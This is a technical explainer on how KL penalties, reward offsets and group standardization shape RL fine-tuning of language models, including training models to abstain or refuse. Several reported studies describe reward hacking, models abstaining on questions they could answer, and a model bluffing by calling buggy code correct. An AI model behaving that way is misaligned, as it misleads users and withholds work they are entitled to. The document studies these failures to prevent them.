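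Suppose the reference policy gives a common response with reward 0 99% of the time and a rare response with reward 1 the other 1%. At β = 0.1, the rare response has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 and the common one has a weight of 0.99, so the rare response's final probability is 0.996. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074 and its probability is about 0.07. Raising its reward from 1 to 5 at β = 0.5 brings the probability back to 0.996. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged at either β.

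A larger β can leave a rare success almost as rare as before. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the reference policy earns any reward with probability p, the total probability that shifts between the reference policy and the best policy is at most (e^(R_max/β) − 1)p. In the example at β = 0.5, this limit is 0.064 and the actual shift is 0.059. If the reference policy succeeded once in a million attempts, the best policy would succeed only about 2% of the time, even at β = 0.1.

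The right β therefore depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β that gives a 90% success rate with rewards of 0 and 1. It is 0.45 if the reference policy succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the same formula gives 0.15. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and computing β from it, which requires estimating the reference policy's success rate.

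### What standardization does to the balance

GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by the group's standard deviation σ but leaves the KL penalty outside the division. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the gap between them becomes 1/σ. In large groups, that gap is 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and about 10 at a success rate of 0.01, so the same KL coefficient β gives a weaker penalty relative to the reward gap on some prompts than on others.

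*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes this as an effective penalty coefficient of βσ. With β = 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.02 on a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.004 on one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty therefore becomes relatively weaker as the policy gets closer to always solving or always failing a prompt.

Rescaling the rewards can't correct this, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. Doubling every reward is therefore no longer equivalent to halving β. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before standardizing preserves their balance, because the division then applies to both. Dropping the division also restores the same effective β for all prompts.

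### Where GRPO comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun also work out which policies GRPO would stop changing. They treat each response as a single action and leave out clipping. In large groups, a policy at rest satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{R(y)-\bar R}{\beta\sigma}}$$

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. The exponential is gone, and the reason is the way GRPO computes its penalty. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y), the penalty on a sampled response is u − log u − 1. On average this equals the ordinary KL divergence, but the program differentiates it while holding the samples fixed. The average gradient is then

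$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The 1 drops out for the same reason that a baseline does, and multiplying by u turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference. GRPO's penalty thus acts as a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Vojnovic and Yun call this the reverse KL, while most other papers cited here call it the forward KL. It mainly penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives, and penalizes it less for adding new ones. When the rare response rises from 1% to 80%, the penalty is 3.2 under the ordinary divergence and 1.5 under the swapped one, before multiplying by β.

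With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the policy settles where p − p_ref = σ/β. The table gives the final probability of the rare response in the earlier example, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| β | Usual solution | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 51% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 80% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |

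GRPO moves much further from the reference policy than the usual solution does when β is large, and slightly less far when β is small. The reference policy also has little effect on where GRPO ends up. With large groups, the better answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero starting probability. However, these results don't show how long training takes. If the policy gives the better answer once in 10,000 attempts, almost no small group will include it.

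Two changes bring back the usual solution. The first is to multiply the penalty on each response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, which restores the ordinary KL divergence. The second is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, σ. With only the first change, the policy can settle at two different probabilities, depending on where it starts. With β = 0.5 and a reference probability of 1%, a policy that starts at the reference would settle near 38%, while one that starts above about 91% would go to 100%, because near 100%, 1/σ grows faster than the pull back toward the reference.

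Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested where to put the KL penalty in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLOO's baseline and no division by σ. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and training was stable. GRPO's version, which puts u − log u − 1 in the loss, was also stable. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss made some runs unstable. Its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Using u − log u − 1 in the reward made training collapse at every β they tried.

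The version with the correct gradient scored higher than the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its relative improvement over the other averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. But the two versions penalize different divergences, so the same β doesn't make the penalties equally strong, and this may explain some of the difference in scores.

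### When only the penalty acts

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the KL penalty is the only part of GRPO's loss that still has an effect. Fatemi and colleagues took the model from their PPO runs and trained it with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero. The minimum response length collapsed, and they report that the model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses receive a lower KL penalty.

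That explanation is doubtful. First, if the policy starts at the reference, u is 1 for every token, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, and something else must have moved the policy first. One candidate is rounding error, which Adam can enlarge when it divides by the recent gradient size. Second, GRPO's penalty gives a token no credit for making the rest of the response shorter, because the program differentiates only the probabilities of tokens it has already sampled. The run shows that a policy can change a great deal when the reward carries no information, but it can't show that the penalty favors short answers.

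The same researchers saw progress stall at the other extreme, when a model had learned to solve all eight of its training problems. The reward then no longer counteracts the KL penalty, which still pulls the policy back toward a less accurate reference. This should continue until wrong answers reappear in some groups. PPO is in much the same position once its value network has learned to predict a constant reward. Discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward before computing the loss removes the penalty's pull on those prompts, along with whatever protection it gave.

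### A cost for every token

PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward, where it adds up over the response. If the policy has drifted so that the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, then at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.001 per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens it totals 1, which is as large as the reward for a correct answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the total penalty grows at least in proportion to length when the policy departs from the reference at a fixed fraction of positions. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), recipes for reasoning models often put the penalty in the loss to avoid penalizing length.

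However, the best policy itself contains no charge for length. Rearranging the exponential solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{R(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

so the total log ratio is the same for every response with the same reward, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. Two equally good responses keep the odds they had under the reference policy. The pressure on length arises during training, when a general change in style has shifted the probabilities of tokens throughout the response. A policy can then lower its cost by writing less or by returning to the reference's style.

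For this reason, the penalty can also keep responses longer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards derived from the models' own confidence, and one such reward made responses much shorter. A penalty with β = 0.005 moderately slowed the decline, and responses were still longer at the end of that run than without the penalty.

### Rewards that pass through a curve

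Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the exponential solution unless the program then applies a curve to the rewards. In that case, the constant determines which part of the curve the rewards fall on.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues use such a curve in a method called Preference As Reward, introduced in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The method subtracts the reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

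$$R' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response. It lies between 0 and 1. The subtraction removes the free constant in the reward model's scores for that prompt.

Suppose the reference response scores 4 and two new responses score 4 and 5. With centering, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. Without centering, they are 0.982 and 0.993, a gap of 0.011. Skipping the subtraction shrinks the gap about twentyfold, which for this pair is like making β twenty times as large. On a prompt where scores lie around 0, skipping the subtraction would barely matter.

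Fu and colleagues tried several such curves while training Gemma2-2B with PPO, and models trained with the centered versions consistently won more comparisons than those trained with the uncentered ones. The next table compares treatments of the reward after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained model against the model before reinforcement learning, and the win rates are corrected for length, so 50% means no change.

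| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Length relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Centering alone did not prevent reward hacking, since standardized rewards did as badly as raw ones. Minimum-maximum rescaling did well. Once the running minimum and maximum settle, it only shifts the rewards and divides them by their range, which is equivalent to raising β. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but increased the win rate. Much of the benefit of Preference As Reward may therefore come from its smaller rewards, and less from the curve itself. Comparing the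 treatments with β tuned separately for each would separate the two effects.

They attribute the benefit mainly to the value network, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. In line with this, the method helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. But GRPO also divides out the reward scale, which would cancel any benefit from smaller rewards, so the result fits both explanations.

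### Reward gaps and mode collapse

A policy suffers mode collapse when it gives only one or a few of the many good responses available. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that maximizing reward alone inevitably leads to mode collapse. A KL penalty should help, but how much it helps depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β.

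The exponential solution gives the odds between any two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the best policy makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores easily differ by 0.1 for no good reason, yet at this β the best policy almost always picks the higher-scoring response of the two.

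The optimal policy favors a less likely response only if its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds its log-probability disadvantage under the reference policy. In one simulation, two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one's log probability was 1.9 lower. The policy should therefore favor the better response once β falls below 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the switch happened somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

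When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so their odds match the reference policy's odds for every β. Lowering β then doesn't make a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to a correct and common one.

In a small test, Qwen2.5-3B received the same reward for producing a 1 or a 2. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula alone does not explain this result, because it predicts that the original odds between 1 and 2 should survive. A run that collapsed to 2 had missed the best policy. The runs probably collapsed because the penalty for doing so is tiny. If the original odds were even, the penalty for giving up one answer would be β log 2, or 0.0007 at β = 0.001, which noise in the updates could easily outweigh.

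Dymetman gives another reason for collapse with right-or-wrong rewards. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy with all wrong answers removed, which keeps the full variety of right answers. But a real model may be unable to represent that policy. Dymetman's example uses strings of three digits from 0 to 2, which are correct if the first and last digits match. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first digit when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% on 000 alone. A model of the same kind that kept more variety was right only about 39% of the time. At small β, even a small gain in success rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

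The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is an offset that differs between responses. Their method, MARA, takes the good response z that the reference policy finds most likely, and gives every response y above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus for unusual responses exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all the good responses are equally likely under the best policy. With this bonus, many runs in the test with 1 and 2 gave both answers about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave an average of 4.1 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 with RLOO and 4.0 before training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could be due to chance. The improvement over RLOO was clearer in the score from a reward model not used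 in training, which was 1.45 compared with 1.28.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that weak regularization does not fully explain mode collapse, which it attributes to maximizing expected return. The two explanations are compatible, because when β is very small the objective is almost entirely expected return.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO, omit the KL penalty by setting β to zero. The argument is that a verifiable reward is exact, so the policy has no reward errors to exploit and doesn't need a penalty to keep it close to a reference policy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) omits the penalty for this reason. In the mathematics runs of Shah and colleagues, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy, which also favors omitting the penalty.

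A policy can still overtrain when the reward is exact. *ARMOR* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on a competition benchmark peaked, then continued training with different values of β, using the peak model as the reference. With no penalty, the benchmark score fell immediately. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, and β = 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate quickly. Although the training reward was correct, the model had learned habits that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones.

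A temporary penalty may be enough in some cases. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Accuracy was about 2% better than in a run that never used the penalty, and the policy stayed random enough to keep improving for longer. Shah and colleagues found that training on responses from an older version of the policy could become unstable without the penalty, but remained stable with β = 0.005.

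Dropping the penalty is riskier with learned rewards because they give the policy more errors to exploit. In *KVPO* (2026), a video generator trained with β = 0 became worse than the original model on every measure, and values between 3 and 5 worked best. Those values are 600 to 1,000 times the β of 0.005 used for database queries, but they aren't directly comparable because the effect of β also depends on the reward scale, standardization and the form of the penalty. A β copied from another recipe may therefore be far too strong or too weak.

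## Refusal and abstention

Abstention means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining for lack of knowledge. Refusal is broader and includes declining on safety grounds. Engineers often give both a hard-coded reward, so an offset applied to the other rewards but not to this one can change how often the model declines. The two still need separate treatment because an answer key shows whether a model that abstained would have been right, but there is no such key for whether a refused request was harmful.

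### The accuracy at which answering pays

A common rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is above λ/(1 + λ). This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 4.5, it should answer only when q is above about 82%.

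The table shows the threshold at λ = 4.5 when a constant is added to all of the rewards or only some of them.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Add 1 to every reward | 2 | −3.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Add 1 to graded answers only | 2 | −3.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Subtract 1 from graded answers only | 0 | −5.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Adding k only to the rewards for graded answers moves the threshold to (λ − k)/(1 + λ). In the last row, answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however confident the model is.

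A partial offset like this can easily happen by accident. Suppose a program centers the grader's scores and fills in the 0 for abstentions afterwards. If the model is right on a share q̄ of the questions it answers, the average score is (1 + λ)q̄ − λ. Subtracting this average leaves an expected reward of (1 + λ)(q − q̄) on a question the model has probability q of getting right, so the threshold for answering becomes q̄, regardless of λ. The threshold also rises during training, because when the model stops answering its below-average questions, q̄ increases and more questions fall below it.

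If abstaining earns exactly 0, scaling only the rewards for graded answers doesn't change how likely an answer must be to be right before answering earns more than abstaining on average. If abstaining earns 0.3, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, that threshold is 0.3, and halving the rewards for graded answers raises it to 0.6.

### How training can end in silence

Chow's rule describes the best policy, but training may not find it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that training with this rule and a KL penalty can lead a policy to abstain on almost every question, including those it would nearly always answer correctly.

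Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ the log-odds under the reference policy. Write m for the expected reward of answering, (1 + λ)q − λ. The gradients of the expected reward and of the KL divergence are then

$$\frac{d}{dv}(p\,m) = p(1-p)\,m, \qquad \frac{d}{dv}\,\text{KL} = p(1-p)\,(v - v_0)$$

The gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy answers. This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so both gradients shrink as the policy stops answering. The KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which is a penalty of 0.002 at β = 0.001.

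This doesn't lead to wrong decisions if every question has its own log-odds. The two forces then balance at v = v₀ + m/β, because the common factor cancels. At β = 0.001, the log-odds rise by 100 for a question with m = 0.1 and fall by 100 for one with m = −0.1, in line with Chow's rule.

A language model uses the same weights for every question. Suppose it would be right 25% of the time on 80% of the training questions and 95% of the time on the rest. At λ = 4.5, the expected reward for answering is −3.1 on the hard questions and 0.7 on the easy ones, an average of −2.4. The quickest way to raise the reward is to answer less often in general, including on the easy questions. To recover, the model has to learn to tell the two kinds apart, but by then it answers so rarely that it gets almost no signal to learn from. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −2.4 toward zero, which looks like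 improvement on a reward curve, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t units of training.

The direction of the KL divergence makes some difference. Che and colleagues calculate that the reversed version still pulls the model toward answering at p = 0, and GRPO's usual penalty follows that version on average, as the previous section explained. But this keeps the answer rate only at around β, so with the numbers above and β = 0.001, the model would answer only about 0.04% of the time. The pull also comes from rare sampled answers with very large weights, so it would be absent from most batches.

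### Silent on questions it could answer

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLOO on short trivia questions, using λ = 4.5. The training mixture resembled the example, with an estimated accuracy of 15% to 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

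On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer these questions correctly, and was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout when the researchers forced it to answer.

In a control run, they set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions. The median then stayed at 1.000 at every check, again in all three runs. So the hard questions had caused the policy to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly 0, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

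In contrast, a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. This model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it knew when it could abstain. Its median still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The final median was 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so many questions were still mostly unanswered.

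The late recovery fits the theory, which describes a very long plateau instead of a permanent trap. Three conditions produce the plateau, and in the policies that the proof covers, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering everything loses reward on average.
- The policy can choose to abstain during training.
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range. The model has to amplify such a signal a great deal before it can answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the amplification needed.

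The researchers built their training mixture to meet the first condition, but ordinary data may meet it too. On AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge that scores answers with λ = 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch in 2025. A model that scored below zero would lose reward if it answered every similar question, unless it did much better on the ones it had skipped. But the experiments cover one model family, and a decision forced into the first token is simpler than an "I don't know" at the end of a long response.

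### Getting better before the answers run out

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a more general form of the same trade-off. One option gives a certain reward b, and the other gives r with probability p and nothing otherwise. The uncertain option has the higher expected reward when pr > b. Adding λ to every reward in the abstention rule puts it in this form without changing which choice is better. Abstaining then gives λ, a right answer gives 1 + λ and a wrong one gives 0, so the condition pr > b is Chow's rule again.

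Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with the advantages of Dr. GRPO. The prompt asked for a last line with either a number or "I don't know", so the model didn't have to decide in its first token whether to answer. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, which puts the critical penalty at λ = 2.34. The table shows the share of held-out problems it answered after 100 training steps.

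| λ | Accuracy needed | Runs | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 99% and 97% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 1% or less |

At λ = 9.38, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Che and colleagues found the same pattern using a special first token, which this experiment did not have.

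The run at λ = 2.93 did not collapse, even though its starting accuracy was too low to make answering worthwhile. The model's accuracy on the training problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering often. Most of this rise seems to be real improvement rather than the result of skipping hard problems, because accuracy rose about as much in the runs at λ = 0.59, where the model hardly ever abstained. At λ = 9.38 accuracy also rose, to 77% and 80%, but answering was worthwhile only above 90%, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. A harsh penalty therefore also removes the practice that would have made the model accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile.

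Most of their other runs reverse the roles, giving the guaranteed reward to a claim that no program can check. A model reads a Python function and says either that it is correct, which always earns b, or that it has a bug, which earns r if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, including the abstention task, no run with pr above b ended in collapse. Some runs with pr slightly below b avoided collapse because the model improved. On a logic task with pr at 95% of b, all four runs recovered, but all four collapsed when the program rewarded the honest verdict at random with the same average reward.

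As in the trivia runs, what the 3-billion-parameter coding model learned on some inputs spread to others. Learning to answer "correct" on correct functions made it give that answer on buggy functions too. With pr at 1.25 times b, the share of buggy functions it reported as buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. Raising pr to three times b increased the reward for finding bugs and caused the opposite error. The model then reported 93% of the buggy functions but called only 45% of the correct ones correct, down from 80% before training. Each of these settings had one run.

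Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for the honest verdict and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On a harder version of the logic task, they first trained the model with a reward only for proofs the program could check. The model then stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, at a reward for the honest verdict where the model without this initial training fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small λ and raise it later. They didn't test this, but their GSM8K runs make it look worth trying.

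### When standardization overrides the penalty

Neither of these studies divided by the standard deviation in its language-model training, so standardization didn't cause the collapses. But standardization can make the size of the penalty irrelevant.

Suppose one response in a group of G answers and the others abstain. Its advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right, like that of the lone correct response described earlier, and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. In a group of eight, that is +2.65 or −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 100. When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains two, GRPO therefore trains as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering is 50%. At λ = 4.5, it then encourages answers on questions the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, although under the rule, the model should abstain on them.

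The penalty takes effect again when a group contains both a right and a wrong answer. With one of each, six abstentions and λ = 4.5, the right answer gets an advantage of +0.92 and the wrong one −2.59. On questions in the disputed range, training therefore pushes the answer rate down when answers are common and up when they are rare. If each question had its own log-odds of being answered, the rate would settle at a level proportional to 1/G, so the group size G would determine how often the model answers these questions. Che and colleagues confirmed the loss of λ by exact calculation and on a four-parameter model of the decision to answer, but not in a full language model.

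Discarding groups that contain only abstentions, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent the collapse. If the policy answers once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight will be discarded. Replacing them makes each update larger but takes about 125 times as many samples, so the expected change per sample stays the same.

Standardization can also favor answering when answers are common. Suppose λ = 9, so answering needs 90% accuracy, and the model abstains on half of its attempts. In one group all four answers are right, and in another three are right and one is wrong, so its accuracy over the two groups is 87.5%, below the threshold. The table shows the sum of the answers' advantages in each group. A positive sum pushes the model toward answering.

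| Group | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, four abstentions | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Three right, one wrong, four abstentions | −3.0 | −0.95 |
| Sum | −1.0 | +3.05 |

The update correctly favors abstaining when rewards are not divided by the group's standard deviation, but dividing reduces the weight of a heavily penalized mistake because the mistake increases that standard deviation.

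Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the size of this effect for their logic task, using the model's measured success rate on each problem. Standardization would move the threshold from about pr = b to about r = b. Under the abstention rule, r is 1 + λ and b is λ, so r is always larger than b. With a similar spread of success rates, no penalty would be large enough to make abstaining the favored choice. They have not tested this prediction in training.

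The same arithmetic can give a tiny reward for abstaining a large effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining a fixed amount. They trained one set of models from scratch and another set that had first learned to imitate a stronger model.

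| Reward for abstaining | From scratch: abstains | From scratch: right | After imitation: abstains | After imitation: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | not run | not run |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.8 | not run | not run | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A reward of 0.05 makes abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. This is equivalent to a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 0.053, far milder than the penalties in the other studies, yet the model trained from scratch ended up always abstaining. Standardization is a likely reason. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65 at any positive reward, and a model that hasn't yet learned to search should produce many such groups. A run without division by the standard deviation would test this explanation.

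Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the model answered it correctly, and to lower that reward whenever a batch contains more abstentions than expected. After imitation training, the model with the best setting answered 52.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 19.2%. When it answered, it was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the model that received no reward for abstaining.

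### Rewards that reduced guessing without a collapse

Other researchers have trained with penalties and seen no collapse. TruthRL, a 2025 method that uses GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, reduced false answers without making the model abstain on everything. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built on TruthRL with two 8-billion-parameter models and reported similar success, with one run per setting.

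Both methods already use λ = 1, so replacing λ by 1, as standardization does, changes nothing. The threshold is 50%, so answering every question loses reward only if the model gets most of the training questions wrong. Che and colleagues suggest that models would often do better than that on curated questions or questions that come with retrieved documents. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing the models' starting accuracy on those questions.

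TIAR also shows how an offset to one outcome's reward can change the advantages of the others. Pan and colleagues wanted to reward abstaining more on hard questions, so they estimated the model's success rate p̂ from the answers in each group and set the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p̂. On a hard question this raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of the rare right answer. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points, while the score for abstaining on the right questions rose by only 0.15. They then kept the abstention reward at 0 and added 1 − 2p̂ to the abstentions' advantages after standardization, so the other advantages didn't change. The added term changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, so it strengthens the existing threshold without moving it. This version beat plain rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on 17 of 31 test sets, a small margin for a single run.

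*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) penalizes abstaining on answerable questions instead of wrong answers. About 30% of the training questions had no answer, for example because a condition was missing. On these questions, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know", or 1 if it also correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and was penalized for saying "I don't know". The table shows how the penalty affected a 3-billion-parameter model.

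| Penalty | Right, answerable questions | Abstains, answerable questions | Abstains, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The penalty raises how likely it must be that a question has no answer before the model should abstain. Suppose the model would be right half the time if the question has an answer, and would correctly explain what is missing if it doesn't. With no penalty, it should abstain once it thinks there is a 33% chance that the question has no answer. This threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 0.5, and to 60% with a penalty of 1.

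Doubling the penalty from 0.5 to 1 had little further effect on answerable questions. One reason may be that Liang and colleagues used GRPO with standardized rewards. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, both penalties give exactly the same advantages.

There was also little risk of total silence. With these rewards, a model that answers everything and is right on 57% of the answerable questions earns about 0.4 per question on average. One that abstains on everything earns at most 0.3 without the penalty and −0.4 with the full penalty. (A separate reward for correct formatting doesn't affect the comparison.)

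### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$2Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

After training, the program shows the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). The penalty λ no longer affects training, so an engineer can change it without retraining the model. The model still answers every question, so it always gets a signal about whether it was right.

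The squared term, known as the Brier score, gives the highest average score when c equals the true probability of being right. On its own, it can reward a model for becoming less accurate on hard questions. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports that probability scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports that probability scores 0.91, because its results are easier to predict. Adding 2Y raises the two averages to 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. Any weight above 1 on Y ensures that higher accuracy raises the average score at every level.

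On the same mixture of questions, three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. One run with the larger model reached 94% accuracy, with 98% of answers passing. Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small added layer that reads the model's internal state. They have not tested confidence that the model states in words.

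They recommend leaving out the division by the standard deviation here as well. If the responses in a group are right or wrong independently of each other, the division distorts the confidence only slightly. But if a model gives the same answer every time, the responses are either all right or all wrong, and Bereket and Leskovec found that standardization drives stated probabilities toward 0 and 1 in that situation.

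### Refusing on safety grounds

These experiments all study declining when knowledge or information is missing. None involved training a model to refuse harmful requests, so applying their results to safety training is an inference. The arithmetic of partial offsets still applies, with the probability that a request is harmful replacing the probability of being right.

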